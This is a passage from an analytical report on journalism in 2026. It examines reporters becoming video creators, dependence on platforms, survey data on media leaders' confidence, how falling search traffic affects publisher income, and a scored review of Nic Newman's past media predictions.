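The International Federation of Journalists, which represents journalists' unions around the world, describes the profession as caught in a "squeeze" between AI and creators (IFJ, 2026). For journalists, the plan to turn staff into creators raises an immediate question about hours. If the Leeds reporter spends an hour a day filming and answering comments, that takes up an eighth of her 40-hour week. The newspaper can accept fewer articles from her, or she can do the extra work unpaid in the evening, when most of the comments arrive.

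The Times of London made room for bigger pieces by publishing fewer stories, and a newspaper could make room for video the same way. Doing this would be harder at a company that also wants each reporter to write more using AI.

Pay becomes complicated once a journalist's personal account earns money. The newspaper can argue that it paid for the reporting, while the reporter can argue that people watch because of her. Both would benefit from agreeing before the first video on who gets the advertising income, who may accept sponsors, and who keeps the account if she leaves. Some journalists avoid the dispute by working partly outside the newsroom. The Reuters Institute discusses hybrid figures such as Owen Jones, who writes a column for the Guardian and runs his own podcasts and newsletters.

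Journalists who appear on camera also give up some of their privacy. Godart writes that her followers even know her living room. A byline already gives an angry reader the journalist's name, and regular videos add a face, a voice and perhaps a recognisable street. Journalists who answer comments also have to read the abusive ones. A publisher can reduce the harm by having someone else moderate comments and by letting reporters decline to appear. But if it promotes the people with the largest followings, a reporter who declines because she has already had threats will hurt her career.

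Many people in the industry still welcome the change. *What publishers can learn from creators* (Tobitt, 2026) reports advice that executives from the Guardian and the BBC gave other publishers in September 2026. Nick Moar, who runs the DMG project, says the best ideas come from people who belong to the communities they cover. For a reporter who enjoys the work, as Jorgenson does, it can be a better job than the promotion to management a newspaper would otherwise offer.

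### Dependence on platforms

Journalists who become creators still rely on companies that can change the rules suddenly. The Reuters Institute reports that SPILNEWS has complained about TikTok's opaque moderation and shadow-banning, where a platform limits how many people see an account without telling its owner. Jorgenson suspected the same in early 2026, after American investors took over TikTok's US business. His videos no longer gained views as quickly, although he admitted he couldn't prove why. Dylan Page, who presents news on TikTok as News Daddy, said the platform had removed five of his videos in two days and that his income per 1,000 views had dropped to the lowest possible rate.

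The advice in the headline of Tobitt's article is to be "audience, not platform, obsessed", which in practice means persuading viewers to follow a journalist somewhere the platform doesn't control. This is hard even for the best creators. When Local News International had 258,000 YouTube subscribers, its free newsletter had 13,000, or about one for every 20 on YouTube.

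## Why leaders trust their own companies more than journalism

In Newman's survey, 53% of media leaders were confident about their own company's business prospects in the year ahead, but only 38% were confident about journalism's. Another 18% were not confident about journalism, and the remaining 44% or so were unsure.

The share of leaders who were confident about their company but not about journalism could be anywhere from 15% to 53%, depending on how many were confident about both.

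### Both questions since 2020

In the 2025 edition of the Reuters Institute's report, one question is "To what extent are you confident about journalism's prospects in the year ahead?" The other is about "your company's business prospects" over the same period. Earlier editions describe the questions slightly differently.

| Edition | Sample | Confident about journalism | Confident about own company | Gap in points |
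|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 233 people, 32 countries | 46% | 73% | 27 |
| 2021 | 234 people, 43 countries | about 50% | 73% | about 23 |
| 2022 | 246 people, over 50 countries | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 2023 | 303 people, 53 countries | not given | 44% | unknown |
| 2024 | 314 people, 56 countries | 47% | 48% | 1 |
| 2025 | 326 people, 51 countries | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| 2026 | 280 people, 51 countries | 38% | 53% | 15 |

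Some of these figures are less certain than others. The 48% for 2024 comes from *News media trends for 2025* (Tobitt, 2025), because the confidence chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2024* covers only journalism. Newman put the 2021 figure for journalism at "pretty much half" on the Reuters Institute's podcast.

Press coverage has sometimes confused the two questions. *News media trends for 2024* (Maher and Ponsford, 2024) presented the 47% for confidence in journalism as leaders' confidence in their own companies. The University of Oxford's *Media publishers less positive about their prospects than last year* presented the 44% for confidence in their own companies in 2023 as optimism about the industry. Together, the two articles suggest a small rise from 2023 to 2024, but the figures come from different questions.

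Confidence in journalism fell 22 percentage points between the 2022 and 2026 editions, and the share who were not confident rose from 10% to 18%. But 2022 was an unusually high baseline. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* reports that 59% of respondents had increased their revenue during 2021, when digital advertising was booming. Confidence in the 2026 edition was only eight points below the 46% in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2020*.

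Leaders' confidence in their own companies also fell 22 points from 2022 to 2026, so the gap between it and their confidence in journalism was the same in both years. Confidence in journalism fell in each edition that gives a figure, while confidence in companies dropped 31 points in one year and then partly recovered. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2023* attributes that drop to rising costs (the price of paper had doubled in some cases), weaker advertising and softer subscription sales.

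The Irish Times' *Media's to-do list for 2026 looks more daunting than ever* (2026) calls the latest edition "even more downbeat than some of its predecessors". That is true of leaders' answers about journalism, but they were less confident about their own companies in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026. The three-point falls between 2025 and 2026 mean little, since three points is about eight people out of 280 and the sample changes every year.

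### Why leaders worry about journalism

Respondents to the 2026 survey worried that AI would make their work less visible and reduce their traffic. On the Reuters Institute's podcast, Newman also described a growing distance between news brands and younger people, and politicians' attacks on the press, which range from insults to lawsuits and include Donald Trump's "Offender of the Week" website, which publicly shames journalists and news organisations. In his report, Newman also points to the end of American aid money, which had supported independent outlets abroad.

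Audience data from later in the year supports the worry about distance. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), the institute's Digital News Report found that trust in news was at 37%, the lowest since 2015. It also found that social media and video networks had overtaken news organisations' own sites and apps as the most common way to get news online.

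Several of these problems would do little direct harm to the income of a well-off newspaper in a stable democracy. Jazmín Acuña, editorial director of El Surtidor in Paraguay, told the Reuters Institute for the report's 2025 edition that "foreign agent" laws were spreading in Latin America and could be used against civil society groups that expose corruption. An editor in Copenhagen could read that, conclude that journalism faces a bad year, and still reasonably expect their own paper's subscriptions to grow.

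News agencies have less reason to see their future as separate from the rest of the industry's, because their customers are other publishers. Phil Chetwynd, global news director of the agency AFP, told the institute for the same edition, "We are dependent on the health of our clients".

### How much income depends on search

The survey also asked which sources of income would be important. In the table below, native advertising means paid material that looks like the publisher's ordinary articles or videos. Platform payments are payments from technology companies, including those for AI licences.

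| Source of income | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription and membership | 79% | 77% | 76% |
| Display advertising | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| Native advertising | 59% | 59% | 64% |
| Events | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| Platform payments | 29% | 36% | 37% |

In 2026, 76% of publishers named subscriptions as an important source of income and 68% named display advertising. These are shares of publishers, not of their income. At least 44% must have named both (76 + 68 − 100), so many companies depend on a mixture.

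Events have grown most since 2022. A publisher can sell tickets and sponsorship for a conference without first attracting heavy traffic to its website, although it needs a reputation and a list of people to invite. Platform payments are less dependable than the table suggests. The share of publishers that considered them important fell from 33% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, then rose to 36%. The drop came as deals with Google and Facebook began to expire and Meta was reportedly refusing to renew its American deals.

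A publisher's income mix largely determines how much money it loses when search traffic falls. A rough estimate is:

share of income lost = search's share of visits × fall in search visits × share of income tied to visits

Two hypothetical publishers each lose 43% of their search visits. Publisher A gets 40% of its visits from search and 80% of its income from advertising tied to visits, while the figures for Publisher B are 15% and 25%.

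A: 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

B: 0.15 × 0.43 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%

If each has $10 million in income and $9 million in costs, A's $1 million profit becomes a loss of about $400,000, while B still makes a profit of about $840,000. The two chief executives could give the same answer about search and opposite answers about their own companies.

The question about search traffic also covers three years, while the one about confidence covers only the next 12 months. If search traffic fell by a steady 17% a year, A would lose about 5% of its income in the first year and still make a profit. So even A's chief executive could expect a 43% fall and feel fairly confident about 2026.

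But this calculation makes B look safer than it is, because it leaves out subscribers who first arrive through search. Suppose B has 100,000 subscribers, and each year 20,000 cancel and 20,000 new ones replace them. If 30% of the new ones discovered B through search, a 43% fall in search visits could mean 2,580 fewer new subscribers a year (20,000 × 0.30 × 0.43).

B would then have about 97,400 subscribers after one year and 93,700 after three. If subscriptions supply the other 75% of its income, the three-year loss is nearly 5% of income, three times the loss from advertising. Subscriber numbers would eventually settle at about 87,100, and the loss at nearly 10% of income. The estimated loss could be too high, since readers who stop at an AI summary may have been the least likely to subscribe. B could also raise its prices. Still, a leader who looks only at next year's budget would miss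 most of the loss.

Some direct evidence links confidence to the business model. In 2025, many of the 56% who were confident about their own business represented richer subscription publishers in Northern Europe or the United States, according to the Reuters Institute. In 2020, public broadcasters stood out for their lack of confidence, partly because of political attacks, falling audiences for scheduled programmes and competition from Netflix and Spotify.

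Business models explain differences in confidence between publishers better than they explain changes over time. The share of publishers prioritising subscriptions hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 editions (79% and 80%), yet leaders' confidence in their own companies fell sharply. Costs and the wider economy also matter.

### Could the gap come from the survey?

Successful companies are probably overrepresented in the survey, which would produce a gap between leaders' confidence in their own companies and in journalism even if every respondent judged correctly. Imagine an industry of 100 publishers, 40 of which have good prospects. If 30 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60 respond, 60% of respondents can truthfully say that their own company will do well, and all 50 can truthfully say that most of the industry won't. The Reuters Institute warned in its 2022 edition that many publishers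 outside the sample still relied on print and broadcasting, and that the outlook for those without a clear digital path was extremely challenging.

Executives also have reasons to sound confident. A chief executive who has spent the autumn persuading investors and staff that a plan will work may repeat the message in a questionnaire out of habit, or may believe it. But executives have little incentive to mislead the institute, because the headline results are totals that don't identify individual companies. Leaders have also admitted doubts. Press Gazette reports that the share with low confidence in their own company rose from 5% in 2022 to 19% in 2023.

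Leaders may also rate their own situation above the general one, as people often do when they think their household finances are in better shape than the national economy. In 2022, 65% of media leaders rated their own organisation's climate coverage as good, but only 34% said the same of climate coverage in general. Dependence on search can't explain that 31-point gap, but the gap isn't clear evidence of bias either, because the sample may have overrepresented good newsrooms.

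The gap between leaders' confidence in their own companies and their confidence in journalism was 27 points in 2020 and 15 in 2022. It almost disappeared in 2024, if Tobitt's 48% is right, and was back to 15 in 2025. A constant bias would tend to produce a fairly constant gap. Self-flattery and a sample of stronger companies may contribute to the gap, but changing business conditions must also affect it, unless the mix of respondents changed a great deal.

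A separate survey gives some evidence that the optimism isn't limited to Newman's respondents. *World Press Trends Outlook 2023-2024* (Radcliffe, Nel and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the publishers surveyed were positive about their own companies' prospects, after a less encouraging result the year before. The survey was for WAN-IFRA, the publishers' association, so its respondents may also have come from the stronger companies.

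The Reuters Institute could separate some of these explanations by breaking down both answers by each company's main source of income. A wide gap among subscription publishers and none among those that rely on advertising would support the business-model explanation. If the gap were equally wide in both groups, bias would look more likely. To find out whether the sample is skewed toward successful companies, the institute would need answers from companies it didn't invite.

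### Confidence, job cuts and results

A company can improve its business prospects by employing fewer journalists. In the 2023 edition, even optimistic leaders expected layoffs and other cost-cutting. An executive could therefore be right to feel confident about a company that later cut jobs, and those cuts may be one reason the same executive was worried about journalism.

Press Gazette counted around 8,000 job losses in major markets in 2023 and around 2,500 in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute. Leaders' confidence in their own companies was 44% just before 2023 and 48% just before 2024. Confidence was lower before the year with more job losses, but two years are far too few to show that it predicts cuts.

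Styli Charalambous, chief executive of the South African publication Daily Maverick, shows how a leader can be confident in his own company but worried about journalism. For the 2022 edition, he said that his company had a "sustainable revenue model in place" and could see its path clearly. Two years later, he told the Reuters Institute that journalism in South Africa was still "in crisis mode" and that the market had shrunk by two-thirds in a decade. The 2025 edition lists Daily Maverick among the companies affected by the recent job losses, so its membership income did not fully protect it from the crisis.

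The results from 2026 are similarly mixed for publishers that sell subscriptions. The Times of London had record audiences without cutting staff, while The Washington Post laid off a third of its newsroom. Vox Media, which depended more on search, began selling parts of its business. These cases fit the idea that dependence on search is dangerous, but the Post's layoffs show that a subscription business can get into serious trouble too.

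Publishers that depend on both search and advertising had the most reason to lose confidence during the year. Chartbeat measured a 40% fall in search visits in the year to July 2026, part of which came before the survey. At that rate, Publisher A would lose about 13% of its income in one year (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.80), almost as much as the media leaders' forecast implied for three years. Publisher B's advertising loss would be only about 1.5% of its income, although it would gain fewer new subscribers in later years.

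## How earlier predictions turned out

Nic Newman has written yearly media predictions for almost 20 years, so his earlier ones can be checked. The Reuters Institute has published them since 2016. According to an author's note, the 2026 edition is the institute's tenth, but counting yearly from the fourth edition in 2019 makes it the eleventh.

### How the series changed

*Journalism, Media and Technology Predictions 2016* (Newman, 2016) drew on a survey of about 130 digital leaders in more than 25 countries and discussed devices at length, including bendable phones and smart mirrors. *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2018* (Newman, 2018) had 194 respondents from 29 countries, and the 2019 edition (Newman, 2019) had 200, also from 29 countries. In 2020 the Reuters Institute adopted a new format that gave more prominence to media leaders' views.

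Newman also asks other specialists for ideas. Paul Bradshaw, who teaches journalism, wrote on the Online Journalism Blog that Newman emails him every December. He answered the email for 2018 with what he called "inevitably doomed predictions". Part of his reply, about stories that readers tap through sideways, appears almost word for word in the 2018 edition, with credit. When Newman and other experts agree about the year ahead, it may be because they have already shared their ideas with each other.

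Newman wrote in the 2016, 2018 and 2019 editions that he could be "held accountable at the same time next year" for any mistakes. The 2026 edition has nearly the same sentence without that promise.

Newman kept the promise best in 2016, in a section called "Last Year's Predictions". He had been right that ad-blocking would spread, but had overestimated sales of the Apple Watch and the role of social media in the 2015 British election. The look-back chapters in the 2018 and 2019 editions mention successes but no failures. The description of one success also differs slightly from the original prediction. Newman had predicted that Facebook or Google would face regular accusations of censorship for removing content that might expose them to fines. A year later, he wrote that he had "correctly predicted" such accusations, but attributed them to efforts against fake news.

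By 2026 the review of earlier predictions was a few sentences long. Newman recalls predicting that the phrases "AI slop", "agentic AI" and "brain rot" would become popular. "Slop" was a good choice, since Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. Oxford University Press had already made "brain rot" its word of the year for 2024, so that was hardly a prediction. The list for 2026 includes "vibe coding", which Collins had already chosen as its word of the year for 2025.

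### Ten predictions that could fail

This section scores only predictions of events that outsiders can check. The deadline is the end of the edition's year unless Newman gave another. A prediction is a hit if the event happened by the deadline and a miss if it happened later or not at all.

| Edition | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Apple Watch sells around 20 million in its first year | About 10 million, by Newman's later figure | Miss |
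| 2016 | Samsung launches a folding phone | It went on sale in September 2019 | Miss |
| 2016 | Apple launches a streaming television service in the US | Apple TV+ started in November 2019 | Miss |
| 2016 | Tablet sales bounce back strongly | They fell again | Miss |
| 2017 | Donald Trump keeps running his own Twitter account as president | He did | Hit |
| 2018 | Some publishers turn away from video | Vox Media cut about 50 jobs, mainly in social video | Hit |
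| 2019 | Folding phones arrive | Samsung's went on sale | Hit |
| 2022 | Trump's social network, Truth Social, launches early in the year | It launched in February | Hit |
| 2022 | Hype over cryptocurrencies and NFTs keeps building | Bitcoin lost over 60% of its value and the exchange FTX collapsed | Miss |
| 2025 | The US cuts federal funding for public broadcasters | Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion in July | Hit |

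(NFTs, or non-fungible tokens, are tradable certificates of ownership, usually for digital items.)

The predictions in the table were chosen because they were easy to check, and most of the others in the series are much vaguer, so five out of ten is not Newman's overall success rate.

The 2016 predictions that missed were mostly wrong about timing. Samsung made a folding phone and Apple started a streaming service, both about three years later than predicted. A publisher that hired designers for folding screens in 2016 would have waited a long time for readers who owned one. Timing also matters for the 43% forecast, which runs to late 2028. If search traffic doesn't fall by that much until 2031, the media leaders will have been right about the direction but will have had more time to prepare than they expected.

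Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. Samsung had shown its folding screen two months before the 2019 edition came out, and Trump's company had already announced Truth Social. The prediction about public broadcasters was harder, because Congress had refused to end their federal funding when Trump proposed it during his first term. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025), which Newman wrote with Federica Cherubini, nevertheless called a cut likely.

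### Voice, podcasts and the metaverse

The media leaders' expectations have a mixed record too. In the 2018 survey, 58% said they would focus on podcasts, and the same share were looking at content for voice-activated speakers such as Amazon's Echo. A year later, 75% expected audio to become more important to their strategies, and 78% expected voice technology to significantly affect how audiences got content "over the next few years".

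By the 2022 edition, the Reuters Institute found that 80% of leaders planned to put more resources into podcasts and other digital audio, but only 14% planned to invest in voice. The questions weren't identical, but the difference is too large for wording to explain. Leaders had been right about podcasts and wrong about voice, and a reader couldn't have predicted this from their earlier answers.

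Predictions about voice have since returned, because AI has made spoken assistants much better. In the 2025 survey, 20% of leaders thought conversational interfaces would be the next big thing and 51% expected them to catch on slowly. Even if voice does become a common way to get news, the 2019 forecast would still have been wrong, because it was about the few years that followed.

Most media leaders avoided the fad for the metaverse, a name for virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or screens. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea, but only 8% of leaders in the survey that winter said they would invest in applications for it. The reason may have been a lack of money rather than doubts about the idea, since two-thirds planned to spend most of their time improving existing products.

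News leaders have been too hopeful about how false information would affect their own standing. In the 2017 edition, 70% thought worries over fake news would strengthen their position, a finding that Bradshaw, on the Online Journalism Blog, called the report's "funniest bit". Some publishers did gain subscribers in those years, but trust in news has since fallen. In the 2026 edition, 52% of leaders thought AI slop and deepfakes could strengthen the position of news media. The Reuters Institute warns that some of this optimism may be wishful thinking, because people who can't tell what is true online don't necessarily turn to journalists.

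Even leaders' plans for the next 12 months can go out of date quickly. In the 2025 survey, the social network Bluesky had a net score of +38 for planned effort, but a year later it was −11. Newman and Cherubini's prediction was a better guide than the publishers' enthusiasm. They had expected Bluesky to win over journalists but not the wider public, and thought it very unlikely to replace X in the short term.

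### The fear about search in 2025

The most relevant earlier prediction is the concern about losing search referrals, which 74% of leaders shared in the 2025 edition. At the time, Chartbeat's total for search traffic was still stable, and traffic from Google Discover had grown 12% in a year. Extending those trends would have suggested little change in 2025, but visits from Google Search fell by a third.

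The leaders had noticed that Google had launched AI Overviews and that rivals such as ChatGPT were adding search, changes that the traffic totals didn't yet reflect. This is one reason to take their later forecast seriously, even though nobody has shown that AI caused most of the fall.

Many publishers in the same survey also expected the chaos of a second Trump presidency to bring more readers, as his first had done for some of them. Instead, average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell 6% in 2025. The publishers were right to fear losing search traffic, but the overall gain many of them expected did not happen.

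Worry is also much easier to get right than a forecast. An editor who thinks there is a 20% chance of losing half the site's search traffic is right to worry, even if traffic then holds steady. The 74% who were worried would have looked equally wise whether traffic fell by 10% or 60%.

None of the survey summaries from the 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2025 editions gives a numerical forecast for search traffic, so there is no earlier search forecast to show whether media leaders usually guess too high or too low. The surveys did ask about Google. In 2018, leaders rated how positively they saw the company from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.44. In 2019, 87% said Google would be important or extremely important to them. In 2020, the Reuters Institute asked them to rate Google's efforts to support journalism.

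### The 2026 predictions so far

Several of Newman's predictions for 2026 can be judged by early December, at least roughly.

| Prediction | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' valuations come down "with a bump" | Anthropic's shares were well above their offer price on 4 December | Miss so far |
| A sitting national leader starts hosting a podcast or YouTube show | Leaders already hosted broadcast shows | No score |
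| Services that help publishers appear in AI answers "explode" | Microsoft and others launched new tools | Hit, but an easy one |
| More publishers turn to Substack | Visits to Substack grew, which doesn't show who publishes there | No score |
| Other countries follow Australia's social media ban for under-16s | France's National Assembly voted for a ban for under-15s | Hit, if a vote counts |
| More media mergers and acquisitions | Vox Media began selling parts of its business | Hit, but an easy one |

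Newman posed his prediction about AI valuations as a question, asking whether they could fall in 2026. The best evidence against a fall is the stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold shares at $83 on 19 November and that they closed the day 17% higher, valuing it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. But on 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, at roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

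Investors were still paying far more than the offer price, so that first week counts as a bump only on a generous reading, and one company's shares don't measure a whole industry. In late November the Bank of England said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, the Reuters news agency reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was warning about a fall that could still come, but if it comes in 2027, the prediction for 2026 will still be wrong.

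As the prediction about a national leader was worded, a leader could have fulfilled it in 2026 by moving a familiar kind of talk to YouTube, without doing much that was new. Newman's examples were Gavin Newsom (the governor of California), Zack Polanski (who leads the Green Party in England and Wales) and Liz Truss (a former prime minister), none of whom was running a country. But national leaders had already presented their own programmes. Hugo Chávez began hosting a weekly one as president of Venezuela in 1999, and Narendra Modi has presented a monthly radio show as India's prime minister since 2014.

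Newman's prediction about social media limits was reasonable, but other governments were already acting when he made it. Denmark and Malaysia had announced plans for age limits in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted in January 2026. Newman also expected some American states to impose restrictions. Virginia had already passed a law in 2025 limiting under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed to more. "Follow suit" could mean announcing, passing or enforcing a ban, and fewer governments would count under a stricter reading.

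The prediction that GEO services would "explode" most clearly got the direction right, but it didn't specify how much growth would count. Specialist firms were already selling these services in 2025, so the prediction could have failed only if the market had stopped growing.

### What a track record can show

Many predictions in the series were almost certain to come true. In 2019, Newman said that people would hear more about blockchain's potential for journalism. A few articles would have made that true, even though Civil, the best-known attempt to build a news business on the technology, closed in 2020. The 2025 edition predicted that the lawsuits against OpenAI by The New York Times and Canadian publishers would be settled or drag on, which only a final judgment within the year could have proved wrong.

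Readers can also overrate a long list of possibilities if they remember only the ones that came true. Newman listed eight deals that "could" happen in 2016, including Apple buying the storage company Box and a rival platform buying Twitter. Neither of those happened. But the list also said that Yahoo might be "downsized/sold/broken up", and in July that year Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's main business.

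Probabilities would make scoring much fairer. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If Newman had given Samsung's folding phone a 90% chance of appearing in 2016, the score would have been 0.81:

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

At 30% it would have been only 0.09. "Expect to see" and "don't be surprised" could each mean either percentage, so readers cannot tell how wrong he was.

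Forecasts can also change what happens. Many media leaders plan to cut back on SEO and evergreen articles, partly because they expect search traffic to fall. Suppose the Leeds newspaper gets 100,000 search visits a month, 40,000 of them to practical guides. If it removes half of its guides and loses half of those visits, its search traffic drops by 20%, nearly half of the forecast fall, even if Google changes nothing. A publisher that responds to the same forecast by improving its guides could lose less traffic.

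The size of the fall in search traffic by late 2028 wouldn't prove whether the media leaders understood Google or whether their worry was reasonable. The institute could learn more by also asking leaders each year how much they expect search traffic to their own company to change over the next 12 months, and how much change they measured over the last 12. It could then compare the forecasts with the measured changes in the following edition.
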